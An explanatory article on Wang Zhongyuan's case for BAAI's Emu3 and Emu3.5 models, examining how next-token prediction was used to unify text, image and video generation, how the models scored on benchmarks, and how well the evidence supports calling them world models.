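# Wang Zhongyuan's case for Emu3 and unified multimodal models as a path to world models

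## What Wang claimed for Emu3 in 2024

Wang Zhongyuan is a Chinese computer scientist who has directed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit research institute, since 2024. In October 2024, BAAI released Emu3, a model that reads and produces text, images and video by predicting the next item in a sequence, as the language models behind chatbots do. Wang said this single method could replace the separate kinds of model then used to make pictures and to interpret them. He also linked it to the larger goals of building world models, which predict how an environment will change, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

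Wang came to BAAI from industry. According to Meituan Technology Team's *Interview with Dr. Wang Zhongyuan*, he studied at Renmin University, worked at Microsoft Research Asia and Facebook, and then built a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) with 1.8 billion entities at the delivery company Meituan. An online profile, labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, adds that he was a vice president at the video company Kuaishou and that he was appointed at BAAI in February 2024, succeeding Huang Tiejun, who is now the institute's chairman. In 贝壳财经's *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview with the financial desk of the *Beijing News*, Wang said the shock of ChatGPT led to the move. He had expected AGI to take forty or fifty years, but in 2023 he began to think it might take four or five. BAAI, founded in November 2018, says it does research that universities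 cannot do and companies do not want to do. Several well-known Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot AI, grew out of it.

### Next-token prediction and its rivals

A language model works on tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary that stand for pieces of text. Next-token prediction, also called autoregression, trains the model to guess each token from the ones before it. After "she put the kettle on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "cloud" a very low one. Written out, the model assigns a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ the probability

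p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the real sequences in the data become as probable as possible. To generate, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats. Nothing in the formula requires the tokens to be words. If a separate network, a vision tokenizer, converts patches of a picture into numbered items from a fixed list, the same procedure can finish a half-drawn kettle patch by patch, or continue a video of one.

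Most image generators of 2024 were diffusion models, which work differently. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real pictures and teaching the model to remove it. Given the request "a kettle on a stove", the model starts from random speckle and removes noise in repeated steps until a kettle appears. Huang compared the process to ink dispersing in water, run in reverse, in an interview that appears in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's video generator Sora are both diffusion models. These models draw well, but they can't answer questions about a photograph.

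To answer questions about photographs, developers used a compositional approach. They joined an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, to an already trained language model. The encoder was usually OpenAI's CLIP, and LLaVA is a well-known example of such a system. Given a photograph of a kettle and the question "is it boiling?", the encoder supplies the numbers and the language model writes an answer, but the system cannot draw the kettle. BAAI wanted to end this split between interpreting images and making them. *Emu3* (Xinlong Wang, Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, starts from the observation that diffusion dominated the generation of images and video while compositional systems dominated their interpretation, so anyone who wanted both had to build two kinds of system.

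"World model" is a looser term, broadly meaning a model that predicts how an environment will change, ideally in response to actions. In the 2026 interview, Wang gave the example of a cup of coffee and a capped bottle of water on a table. People carry the coffee more carefully because they foresee that spilling it would ruin the carpet, while knocking over the bottle would do little harm. Researchers disagree about how much a system must predict, and in what form, to count as a world model. Generating realistic video is not enough to show that a system is one, since a clip of spilling coffee can look convincing even if the coffee goes somewhere real coffee would not.

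### From the February decision to the June roadmap

In February 2024, the month of Wang Zhongyuan's appointment, BAAI assigned about 50 people to a single model that would learn by next-token prediction alone. Earlier work gave reasons to doubt this approach. Researchers had been generating images from tokens since OpenAI's first DALL-E in 2021, but Xinlong Wang and colleagues judge that these efforts, and later ones in video, either performed worse than diffusion models or relied on extra components. BAAI's own first Emu model had combined a language model with a diffusion model. Even after finishing Emu3, the team wrote that there had been little evidence that the method could compete outside language.

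Huang later explained in Geopolitechs why an institute like BAAI would try it anyway. Companies, he said, hold back while a technical path remains "more of a belief than a proven solution", and professors can lose a year raising money for a team. BAAI already had money and staff. He called autoregression the only path that can handle every kind of data, but conceded that its extension to all data is "still just our belief", which only results can confirm.

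Wang made this bet as part of a broader forecast at the BAAI Conference in June 2024. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) gives the best account from the time. Wang began with language models, which had supplied the understanding and reasoning he thought general AI needs. Developers were then adding images and other data to those models. He granted that this made the models more capable, but said it was not the final route to an AI that perceives and understands the physical world. Such an AI would require unified models that take in and produce several kinds of data, and these would advance "towards a world model". He expected large models to then enter the physical world through robots and other hardware, help scientists find the laws of the microscopic world, and eventually lead to general intelligence.

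BAAI now presents this forecast as foresight. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), a report on the institute's conference two years later, says the 2024 roadmap explicitly named world models as the next generation of large models. The 2024 report confirms only the order of the steps. It doesn't include a definition of a world model from Wang, so a listener in June 2024 could not have said how to recognise one.

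The roadmap put the world model at a later stage than the unified model. Yet at the same conference, before the Emu3 paper was out, BAAI showed an early version of Emu3 and called it a "native multimodal world model". "Native" means that training mixed several kinds of data from the start. Synced lists "understanding the physical world" among the model's current abilities.

### The October launch

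The Hugging Face listing of *Emu3* dates the paper to 27 September 2024, and BAAI formally launched the model on 21 October. Wang called it the institute's "largest technological contribution in recent years", according to Jiang, in *Beijing AI academy launches new multimodal model in ‘largest tech contribution’*. He made fuller statements in a press release, which Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) reported, and in an interview with *Science and Technology Daily*, which 华 (2024) wrote up in Chinese in *原生多模态世界模型Emu3发布*.

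Wang Zhongyuan's claims are hard to separate from the paper's. One sentence that Xinhua attributes to him, about turning images, text and videos into tokens and training "a single transformer from scratch", appears almost word for word in the paper's abstract. (A transformer is the type of neural network that most language models use.) The overlap is unsurprising, since the paper lists him as one of three senior leads. Xinlong Wang led the project, with eight core contributors under him. Wang Zhongyuan's distinct role in 2024 was to make the public case for the model.

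Wang Zhongyuan's case went beyond the paper in two respects. First, he stated the conclusion more strongly. Xinlong Wang and colleagues report "strong evidence" that high-quality multimodal models, too, can be built on next-token prediction. The press release says Emu3 "successfully validates" this claim, and in the Chinese interview Wang Zhongyuan said Emu3 had proved that next-token prediction can achieve high performance on multimodal tasks.

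The other is the term "world model", which appears in the press coverage and in BAAI's own launch text, 智源研究院 (2024), but not in the paper. The closest the paper comes is to say that Emu3 can "simulate some aspects of environments, people and animals in the physical world". The launch text has the same sentence in Chinese, except that it omits the qualifier "some aspects of". The paper also cites OpenAI's report on Sora, whose title includes the phrase "world simulators", but does not use that phrase for Emu3.

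### Four claims and the evidence they need

Wang makes four claims without separating them: that one training objective can unify text, images and video; that a simple architecture is easier to scale and industrialise; that Emu3 is a world model; and that it opens a path to general intelligence. A good result on one of them is little evidence for the others.

Unification is the easiest claim to test. The test is whether a model matches good specialist models of similar size and date at both generating and interpreting images and video. Ideally, the same trained network would do both. Emu3 only partly does this, because BAAI trained one network on everything but then fine-tuned separate versions for generation and for answering questions. In a stricter sense of "unify", each skill would help the other, so that a model that learns to draw kettles also gets better at interpreting photographs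 of them. Showing this would require comparing a joint model with separate models trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. The 2024 paper reports no such comparison.

Wang said Emu3 "has the potential to converge infrastructure development onto a single technical path", according to the English version in Du (2024), *Beijing Academy of AI unveils next-gen multimodal model Emu3*. This is plausible because companies already have chips, software and expertise for next-token language models, and they can use the same equipment for everything if pictures become tokens too. He then added, more firmly, that the simple design "will facilitate industrialization".

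Evidence about scaling would come from a series of models that differ only in size and whose errors fall in a regular way as they grow. Emu3 came in one size, 8 billion parameters, which is not enough to establish a trend. Industrial value depends on cost and adoption, and a simple design may still be expensive to run. The tokenizer turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, which the model has to produce one after another. A fair test would compare the price of an image or a second of video with that of a diffusion model of equal quality, and then see which one companies chose.

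Supporting the world-model claim requires checking the model's predictions against real events. An experimenter could show the model the start of a real video, hide the rest, and measure whether the continuation is physically correct, not just sharp. A harder test would vary the action (the hand pushes the cup, or lifts it) and check whether the predicted outcome changes as it should. Xinlong Wang and colleagues took a more modest approach, having Emu3 extend two-second clips by another two seconds and printing sample frames for readers to judge. They say that extending a clip by eight seconds is feasible, but they give no score for physical correctness.

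Speaking of world models in general, the researcher An Bo told the newspaper 环球时报 that short stretches look lifelike, but errors build up in longer ones until objects vanish or the laws of physics fail. An eight-second test would not reveal much of this. At the launch, Wang described robots and autonomous driving as future uses of world models, which fits an early prototype better than a finished example.

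The paper's claim about general intelligence is as strong as Wang's, and perhaps stronger. Wang said, in the original Chinese reported by 华, that Emu3 offers broad technical prospects for building multimodal AGI; Du translates this as "paving the way". The paper concludes that next-token prediction is bringing "us closer to the realization of artificial general intelligence". 智源研究院 opens with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that predicting the next token well enough would help people reach AGI, and closes by saying only that the method may lead to AGI.

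No single release could establish a claim of this kind. Better evidence would be that larger models succeed at more tasks they weren't trained on, along with some sign that images and video add abilities that text alone does not. The second kind of evidence has become more important. By November 2026 Wang was telling 贝壳财经 that large models already showed AGI-level ability in programming, mathematics and science, but that AGI in the physical world remained far off. If he is right, the case for Emu3's route to general intelligence depends largely on whether such models can predict physical events, the claim for which BAAI had the least evidence in 2024.

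## How Emu3 works and how it scored in BAAI's tests

Emu3 consists of two networks. A vision tokenizer with about 0.3 billion parameters turns pictures into codes and codes back into pictures, and a transformer with 8 billion parameters predicts the codes. The paper's subtitle, "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", applies only to the transformer, because BAAI trained the tokenizer separately with other methods.

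### From a photograph to a loss

BAAI first filtered Emu3's training images, discarding small ones and using an automatic aesthetic score to remove most unattractive ones. A captioning model then wrote a long description of each remaining image. Xinlong Wang and colleagues made this captioner by fine-tuning BAAI's earlier Emu2 model on about a million captions from OpenAI's GPT-4V. Emu3 therefore learned to generate images largely from long, machine-written descriptions, which later affected its test scores.

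The tokenizer divides the photograph, scaled to about 512 by 512 pixels, into a grid of 64 by 64 cells. It summarises each cell in four numbers, then replaces them with the closest entry in a fixed codebook of 32,768 entries. That entry's position in the codebook is the token. The photograph of the kettle is now a list of 4,096 whole numbers. Each number carries 15 bits (2¹⁵ is 32,768), so the list takes up 7,680 bytes, about a hundredth of the size of the raw pixels.

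Compression this heavy loses detail. When BAAI encoded and decoded 3,172 stock videos at 512 by 512 pixels, the output had a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.69 decibels, or a typical error of about 19 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The transformer receives only the tokens, so it can't use or generate the detail that the tokenizer drops.

Next, BAAI lays the example out like a document, in this order: a start marker, the caption, a line of plain text giving the picture's resolution, the 4,096 codes with a marker at each line break, and the closing markers. With this layout, the model has to predict the picture from the words. In part of the data the caption comes after the picture, so the same objective also trains the model to predict the words from the picture.

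The transformer closely follows Meta's language model Llama 2. The main change is a larger vocabulary of 184,622 items, in which word pieces and picture codes sit side by side. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where wᵢ = 1 for text and wᵢ = 0.5 for vision tokens

Here xᵢ is the token that comes next. The term is a penalty that is zero if the model gave xᵢ a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. A model that guessed evenly among all 32,768 codes would have a penalty of about 10.4 per vision token, which the weight halves to 5.2.

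BAAI added the weight to keep vision tokens from dominating the training, but it changes little within a single example. If the kettle's caption is 100 tokens long, the picture accounts for 2,048 of the 2,148 units of weight, or 95%, compared with 98% if all tokens counted equally. Text-only documents in Chinese and English do more to reduce vision tokens' share of the weight.

### Why five seconds of video fills the model

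BAAI trained the transformer in two stages. The first used text and images, with a context (the longest sequence the model can handle at once) of 5,120 tokens, enough for one picture and its caption. The second added video and raised the context to 131,072 tokens.

The jump was needed to fit Emu3's standard clip, which runs five seconds at 24 frames a second, or 120 frames. The tokenizer merges every four frames into one, leaving 30 token frames of 4,096 tokens each, or 122,880 tokens in total. These fill 94% of the context, not counting the caption and markers.

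The full context would hold 32 token frames, or 5.3 seconds. Xinlong Wang and colleagues describe Emu3's videos as infinitely extendable because the model can keep predicting from the most recent frames, but it must then drop the oldest ones. If a hand hides the kettle's lid behind the stove in the first second, a model working on the tenth second has no record of where the lid went. To serve as a world model and not just a video generator, it would need to retain that information.

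### Two versions after training

After this shared training, BAAI trained separate versions for generation and understanding. For generation, it continued training on selected high-quality images and videos, counting only the loss on vision tokens. It then had the model generate eight to ten pictures for each prompt, asked three people to rate them, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the best picture over the worst. This produced a variant called Emu3-DPO. For understanding, BAAI started again from the shared model and counted only the loss on text, training first on image descriptions and then on questions and answers.

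BAAI's code page for *Emu3* offers two sets of weights, Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat. BAAI did not show that one final network could achieve all the scores below.

### Images: ahead of SDXL, behind the best

BAAI mainly compared Emu3 with three open models: SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, for images; LLaVA-1.6 for understanding; and Open-Sora 1.2 for video. It said Emu3 surpassed all three. All were well known, but SDXL was already more than a year old.

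GenEval tests whether a generated picture matches a short prompt, including the number, colours and positions of objects. Emu3 scored 0.66, against 0.55 for SDXL and 0.74 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Emu3 got that score only after GPT-4V had expanded the prompts. With the original prompts it scored 0.54, just below SDXL. Most of the gain came from two of the six categories. The score for placing objects correctly relative to each other rose from 0.17 to 0.49, and the score for giving each object its own colour rose from 0.21 to 0.45.

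Xinlong Wang and colleagues argue that short prompts understate the ability of a model trained on long captions. They also note that OpenAI had used a prompt rewriter for DALL-E 3, which scored 0.67. The argument is reasonable, but SDXL was tested without one in this comparison.

DPG-Bench is fairer to both, since its prompts are already long. Emu3 scored 80.60 and Emu3-DPO scored 81.60, well above SDXL's 74.65. DALL-E 3 scored 83.50, the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 scored 84.08, and Playground v3 had the highest score in the comparison, 87.04.

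BAAI also had three people judge each model's images for 100 prompts, on visual quality and on how well they followed the prompt. Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. A hundred prompts are too few to rank models that close, but the human ratings are a useful check on the automatic scores, which don't always agree with them. For example, DPO improved the human ratings but lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.64.

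These results support a narrower version of Wang's claim about images, that a next-token model could generate them about as well as good diffusion models of the previous year. Earlier next-token models had not managed this. Meta's Chameleon, for example, scored 0.39 on GenEval.

### Video: a good score with some help

For video, BAAI used VBench, which combines 16 measures of quality and of agreement with the prompt. Emu3's 2024 score of 80.96 placed it fifth of 14 models, and it was the only one that wasn't a diffusion model. It scored higher than Open-Sora 1.2 (79.76) but lower than two commercial systems, Kling (81.85) and Gen-3 (82.32). Xinlong Wang and colleagues wrote at the time that Emu3 fell short of both commercial systems, though some press coverage has credited it with beating them, which the scores contradict.

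Emu3's rank varied widely across the measures that make up the total. It scored highest of the 14 models for the amount of movement in its videos, with 79.27 compared with Kling's 46.94. It scored lowest for showing the human action named in the prompt, with 77.71, while every other model scored above 86.

A more serious qualification, given in an appendix to the *Emu3* paper, is that BAAI ran the transformer's videos through two further networks before submitting them. One steadied the picture and the other enlarged it fourfold. BAAI built the steadying network from part of Stable Video Diffusion, a diffusion model, and trained it to bring the tokenizer's output closer to the original footage. The 80.96 is therefore the score of the whole pipeline. BAAI gives no score without the extra networks, so their contribution is unknown, and the lead over Open-Sora is only 1.2 points.

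None of these results test Emu3 as a world model. The 11 VBench measures BAAI reported cover qualities such as smoothness, style and whether the right objects appear, so a video of water flowing up into a kettle could score well on all of them. The two-second continuations, which BAAI showed only as examples, come closer to testing prediction but involve no actions. Emu3's training sequences contained captions and frames but had no place to record the movements of a hand or robot, so nobody could ask the model to compare the results of two precise movements.

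### Understanding: strong on text and charts

BAAI compared Emu3 with LLaVA-1.6 on 15 benchmarks of questions about images. Emu3 scored higher on seven and lower on eight. Its best result was on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where it scored 687 out of 1,000 against LLaVA-1.6's 532. It also did well on charts and diagrams. It was behind on MMMU, a test of university-level questions (31.6 against 35.1), and on the broad test MMBench (58.5 against 67.4).

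The claim that Emu3 surpassed LLaVA-1.6 is based on an average over 12 of these benchmarks. Calculated from the published scores, the averages are 62.1 for Emu3 and 61.7 for LLaVA-1.6. Emu3 leads on only four of the 12, and its average would be clearly lower than LLaVA-1.6's without its large margins on OCRBench and the chart test ChartQA.

Another problem is that Emu3 was trained on images from the training sets related to seven of the 15 benchmarks. This makes a good score easier to get, though it doesn't mean the test questions were in the training data. LLaVA had the same advantage on five of the seven, but not on ScienceQA, where Emu3 led by 19 points, or InfoVQA, where it led by almost seven. Only two of Emu3's seven wins, OCRBench and SEED-Bench, were on benchmarks without this overlap.

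Still, the rough tie was notable because LLaVA-1.6 started with a trained language model and image encoder, while Emu3's transformer was trained from scratch. This difference may also explain the pattern of scores, since reading a chart depends mostly on what is in the picture, whereas MMMU draws on knowledge that a good language model already has.

### How newer unified models compare

By late 2025, these scores were no longer competitive. *EMMA* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced a unified model from Huawei and compared it with others, including DeepSeek's Janus-Pro and ByteDance's BAGEL. The table shows their figures beside Emu3's from 2024.

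| Model | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | DPG-Bench | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, 8B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 80.60 | 31.6 | 58.5 |
| Janus-Pro, 7B | 0.80 | – | 84.19 | 41.0 | 79.2 |
| BAGEL, 7B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 85.07 | 55.3 | 85.0 |
| EMMA, 4B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 85.63 | 62.5 | 85.8 |

EMMA is half Emu3's size and scores about twice as high on MMMU. So Wang was right that one model could both draw pictures and interpret them well. But EMMA uses next-token prediction only for text and makes images by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

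*JUICE* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant type of unified model as this kind of mixture, in which a language model writes text token by token and guides a diffusion or flow-matching component that makes images. Of the ten earlier models the paper lists, only Chameleon, from 2024, generates images by next-token prediction. The paper's own model does not use next-token prediction even for text, and scores 0.88 on GenEval with 2.1 billion parameters.

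EMMA's higher scores don't prove that next-token prediction is worse for images. EMMA began with Qwen3, a much stronger language model than any available to Emu3's developers, and its own developers had another year's worth of data and techniques. A comparison of training objectives would have to hold the language model, data and techniques constant.

The models differ more clearly in how much computation they need. In *PixelUMM*, Wei, Ren and colleagues (2026) drop the tokenizer and feed the model blocks of raw pixels, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and four frames. A four-second video at 512 by 512 pixels and 24 frames a second becomes 24,576 tokens. Emu3 would need 98,304 tokens for the same clip and would have to generate them one at a time, whereas PixelUMM refines the whole clip together over multiple steps.

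### The *Nature* paper and robots

Early in 2026, *Nature* published BAAI's work on Emu3 as *Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models*. In the interview that Geopolitechs carried in English, Huang said BAAI had completed the research in 2024 with the first version of Emu3.

The important addition was robot manipulation. According to Huang, the team converted Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. They tested it on CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm must carry out five instructions in a row, such as opening a drawer and then moving a block. Huang said it matched models designed for robotics. He stressed that the team had turned actions into tokens too, and contrasted this with approaches that need extra stages of video training.

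*Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (Yuqi Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a related paper with BAAI co-authors, shows in detail how such a conversion can work. The team started with Emu3's weights from the end of the first training stage, before it was trained on video. They compressed short stretches of robot movement into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and placed these between the images, so that each sequence is an instruction followed by alternating images and actions. They first trained the model to predict the frames of 622,000 robot videos from an instruction and the opening image, with no record of the movements, and then trained it to predict the actions.

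The resulting model, UniVLA, completed an average of 4.63 of the five CALVIN instructions in a row, compared with 4.49 for the best earlier system. In an environment missing from the training data, it averaged 4.41. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 95.5% of the time, ten percentage points more than π₀-FAST, a leading robot model.

In the most informative experiment, Yuqi Wang and colleagues left out parts of the training. Without training to predict frames, the model completed an average of 1.46 instructions. Extra training on actions lowered the score to 0.52. Training on the videos without their instructions raised it to 3.59, and including the instructions raised it to 4.61. When the researchers skipped the separate video step and trained the model to predict frames while it learned the actions, it scored 4.42, which fits Huang's remark that extra video stages aren't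 necessary.

This supports Wang's idea better than anything in the 2024 paper, because it shows that learning to predict what a camera will see next can make a robot much better at acting. The 2026 conference version of *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* adds that training a model to generate images can improve its understanding of them, which unification in the stricter sense requires.

UniVLA's CALVIN result is weaker evidence about Emu3 itself, because UniVLA learned how scenes change from robot videos, not from Emu3's own video training. CALVIN scores are also based on completed instructions, so a model can score well even if the frames it predicts are physically wrong.

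## Emu3.5 and Wang's changing definition of a world model

BAAI released Emu3.5 in October 2025, with Wang again among the senior leads. *Emu3.5* (Cui, Chen, Deng et al., 2025) calls the model a world model in its first sentence and says it "natively predicts the next state across vision and language". The Emu3 paper had not called its model a world model. By June 2026 Wang was using a stricter definition with four requirements. BAAI's published tests don't show that Emu3 or Emu3.5 meets them.

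### One frame every four seconds

Emu3.5 has 34.1 billion parameters, about four times as many as Emu3, and BAAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. The training objective is the same as Emu3's, including the half weight on vision tokens. The biggest change is in the data. Sequences made from 63 million internet videos account for 55% of the training mix. The videos average six and a half minutes and would take about 790 years to watch.

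To make these sequences, BAAI's software splits each video into scenes. It takes the middle frame of a short scene and frames at regular intervals from a long one. A speech-recognition model transcribes the soundtrack, and the frames and sentences are then combined into one sequence in chronological order. A video about making tea might become a picture of an empty kettle, the words "fill it to the line", and a picture of a full kettle.

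On average, the software keeps one frame every 3.7 seconds. A new tokenizer also represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what Emu3 used. Emu3.5's context of 32,768 tokens is shorter than Emu3's, but it fits 32 such pictures, which span about two minutes at the average rate, compared with five seconds for Emu3.

Sparse frames work well for events that unfold over minutes, such as cooking a meal or assembling a shelf, but poorly for fast ones. A cup knocked off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so Emu3.5's frames will usually show the cup on the table and then the pieces on the floor. The model can learn from them that falling cups break, but very little about how cups move as they fall.

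BAAI trained Emu3's transformer from scratch, and Wang made this part of his case in 2024. But Emu3.5 starts from the weights of Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. BAAI then trained all the weights on mixed data, so Emu3.5 isn't a compositional system like LLaVA, but it is no longer strictly "native" because it began as a language model.

### Diffusion comes back in

Emu3.5 produces only keyframes, so BAAI added a separate video decoder to fill the gaps between them. This decoder is a diffusion model built from the open video generator Wan2.2 and trained on clips of up to five seconds. To show the cup falling, Emu3.5 generates the images before and after the fall, and the decoder generates the frames in between. A second, optional diffusion decoder, based on Stable Diffusion 3.5, sharpens still images and doubles their resolution.

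Diffusion also made Emu3.5 faster. Generating the 4,096 tokens of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image one at a time took 512 seconds in BAAI's basic set-up. Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA) instead fills all 4,096 positions with noise and revises them together over multiple steps. At each step, the model can use the preceding text and images as well as every other position in the same picture. In ordinary next-token prediction, a token in the top row cannot depend on anything below it, because the model hasn't generated it yet. Emu3.5 still generates text one token at a time.

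DiDA cut the time to generate an image to 22 seconds, and BAAI's figure of about 20 times faster comes from this result. With BAAI's optimised software, it cut the time from 120 seconds to 10, a smaller speedup. Quality hardly changed. The GenEval score stayed at 0.86, and the DPG-Bench score fell from 88.26 to 87.46, still well above Emu3's 80.60.

Even with these additions, part of the claim that next-token prediction is enough still holds. DiDA took only a few billion tokens of extra training, less than a thousandth of the total, so Emu3.5 must have learned to model images mostly by predicting the next token. BAAI followed next-token training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for attractive pictures, legible text and agreement with the prompt, but language-model developers do much the same.

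The evidence gives less support to Wang's argument that a single, simple design would be easier to industrialise. BAAI needed diffusion to make continuous video and to generate images at a practical speed. The model's download page, BAAI's *Emu3.5* (2025), offers weights without DiDA, warns that an image may take several minutes, and lists the faster weights as still to come. It also recommends a separate version of the model for single images.

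### What ChatGPT's preferences can show

On still images, Emu3.5 roughly matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana. On the editing benchmark ImgEdit, for example, Emu3.5 scored 4.41 and Gemini scored 4.28. BAAI also compared the two models on four tasks that require a series of pictures and text, and used ChatGPT to choose the better answer.

| Task | Emu3.5 preferred | Tie | Gemini preferred |
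|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a story in pictures | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| Showing how to do something, step by step | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| World exploration | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Robot manipulation | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% |

World exploration and robot manipulation are the tasks most relevant to world models. In the exploration task, the user describes a place or gives a picture of it, and the model shows what a visitor would see while moving through it. The user can direct each step or let the model choose the path. BAAI fine-tuned Emu3.5 on 200,000 examples made from walking and driving videos, some of them from games. ChatGPT judged eight qualities, including whether the path was plausible, whether the space stayed consistent and how good the pictures and text were.

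In the manipulation task, Emu3.5 breaks a job such as folding a T-shirt into steps. For each step, it writes an instruction and generates a picture of the scene as it should look afterwards. The test had 331 samples covering five types of robot and more than 50 jobs of three to 13 steps. Only ten samples began with new photographs of real rooms. Another 109 came from held-out robot data, and BAAI made 192 by having Gemini change the lighting, the background or the position of the robot's arm. ChatGPT's six criteria included consistency with physical laws, image quality and the clarity of the instructions.

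Emu3.5 won about 222 manipulation comparisons and lost about 101, a margin too wide to be chance. But a preference test can't establish Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the model maintains "strict compliance with physical laws". Preferences are relative, so the better of two physically impossible sequences still wins. Each preference also combines all the criteria, and BAAI gives no separate result for physics. A judge may prefer a sequence for its clear pictures and sensible steps even if it shows a robot filling a cup from a kettle whose water level never drops. BAAI doesn't report checking ChatGPT's verdicts against human ones. Emu3.5 had also been trained on nearly a million robot examples in this format, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is a general image generator and editor.

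BAAI could have tested Emu3.5 more directly by comparing its predicted pictures with the real ones for the 109 samples from held-out data, since robot recordings show what happened next. It could also have had a robot carry out the plans.

The paper is more cautious in its list of future work. It says that new abilities such as visual storytelling and guidance are "still under-evaluated" and calls for systematic benchmarks and human evaluation. It also says that 1,024 tokens is still too many for a small image and that generation needs to be faster. It lists using Emu3.5 as the basis for robots that act in the physical world as future work too.

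### From "next state" to "next physical state"

In the Emu3.5 paper, a "state" is the next picture or passage of text in a sequence. Emu3.5 still predicts it token by token, so next-state prediction was a new description of the old objective. Wang also spoke in 2025 of a third scaling paradigm, a new way to improve AI by using more data and computing. People usually take the first two to be pre-training on text and the additional training and computing behind reasoning models.

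The paper offers some support for this idea. As training went on, Emu3.5 got better at predicting nine sets of held-out data, including a kind of exploration sequence that wasn't in its pre-training data. This is closer to a test of prediction than ChatGPT's preferences are, because the predictions are checked against real data. But most tokens in a picture record things like texture and lighting, so the average can improve without the model getting better at predicting physics. The results also come from one training run at one model size. Comparing Emu3 with Emu3.5 doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the data, tokenizer and starting weights also changed.

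In January 2026 Wang applied the phrase to the whole field. Presenting BAAI's forecast for the year, he said AI was moving from predicting the next word to "predicting the next state of the world", according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*. In the forecast, BAAI said its own Wujie multimodal world model, the family that includes Emu, had verified this approach, 勃潺 (2026) reports in *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势*.

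At the BAAI Conference in June, Wang added the word "physical" to his definition of a world model. "Video generation does not equal a world model," he said in Chinese in an interview with 董 (2026), *对话智源王仲远*. He said a language model predicts the next token, responds to prompts and learns by passive observation. A world model should predict the next physical state, respond to states, interact actively and handle every kind of data. Emu3.5 is on the language-model side of each contrast because it predicts tokens, responds to prompts, learned mostly by observing videos and handles only text and images.

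In *专访智源研究院院长王仲远* (邱, 2026), Wang attributed much of the confusion to OpenAI's description of Sora as a "world simulator". BAAI also contributed by calling Emu3 a world model in 2024 on similar evidence.

### Emu3 and Emu3.5 against the four requirements

Wang's first requirement is physical correctness, meaning that gravity, fluids, the refraction of light and the motion of objects must follow the laws of the real world. He told 邱 that a video generator will readily produce a herd of flying pigs, and that a robot whose "brain" could not tell real from fictional physics might think it was Iron Man, with serious consequences. In 钛媒体's *智源王仲远*, he traced the problem partly to training data full of films and science fiction.

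The warning applies to Emu3.5 too. Its training videos include animation and games, and BAAI fine-tuned it to illustrate fairy tales. This may not be a problem, since a model could learn that pigs fly in cartoons but not in farm footage. But someone would have to test whether it still distinguishes the two when a robot depends on it, and BAAI published no such test for Emu3.5. It also published no physical correctness score for either model.

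The effects of actions must also be traceable. In Wang's example, what happens when a bottle of water falls depends on whether the cap is on. Emu3 could represent an action only by describing it in a caption. Emu3.5 goes further, since its exploration data links instructions to camera movements and its robot data links each instruction to a result. A user can ask what the scene will look like after "pick up the bottle" or "knock the bottle over". But these actions are described only in words, without speed, angle or force, and BAAI did not measure whether the predicted outcome changed correctly when the action changed.

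Wang illustrated consistency over time with a scene of someone filling a bottle beside a clock. If the camera turns away and comes back ten seconds later, the clock should have advanced by ten seconds. Emu3 could barely attempt this because its context covered only five seconds. Emu3.5's context covers about two minutes, but the gaps between its training frames vary, and a model needs information about how much time each gap represents to set the clock correctly.

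The last requirement is generalisation, meaning that one model should serve as a base for robotics, physical simulation, scientific prediction and other uses. Emu3.5 does best on this requirement. The same pre-trained model learned all four tasks in the table, and in one example it planned how to fold a T-shirt that lay the opposite way round from those in its training data. However, these tasks produce only pictures and text, and none involves industrial simulation or science.

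Wang acknowledged much of this gap. When 董 asked how the new world models differed from the previous year's multimodal models, he said Emu had at first combined only text, images and video, without even sound or action. The earlier work had not solved the problems of actions and stronger physical constraints. Yet in 界面新闻's *专访智源王仲远* (2026), he still described Emu3.5 as both a multimodal model and a world model. The two statements are compatible if "world model" includes early, partial attempts, but Wang did not apply the term that broadly to video generators.

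### Four routes and a fifth

Wang sorts existing world models by what they represent:

- Language-centred models describe the world in words. He includes vision-language-action models and says they do not grasp physical consequences.
- Pixel-centred models, such as Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, predict images.
- Models centred on three-dimensional structure, such as Marble from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, rebuild the geometry of a scene. Wang objects that geometry is not the same as physical state.
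- Models centred on visual representation, such as Yann LeCun's JEPA family, predict a compressed summary of what comes next in place of its pixels.

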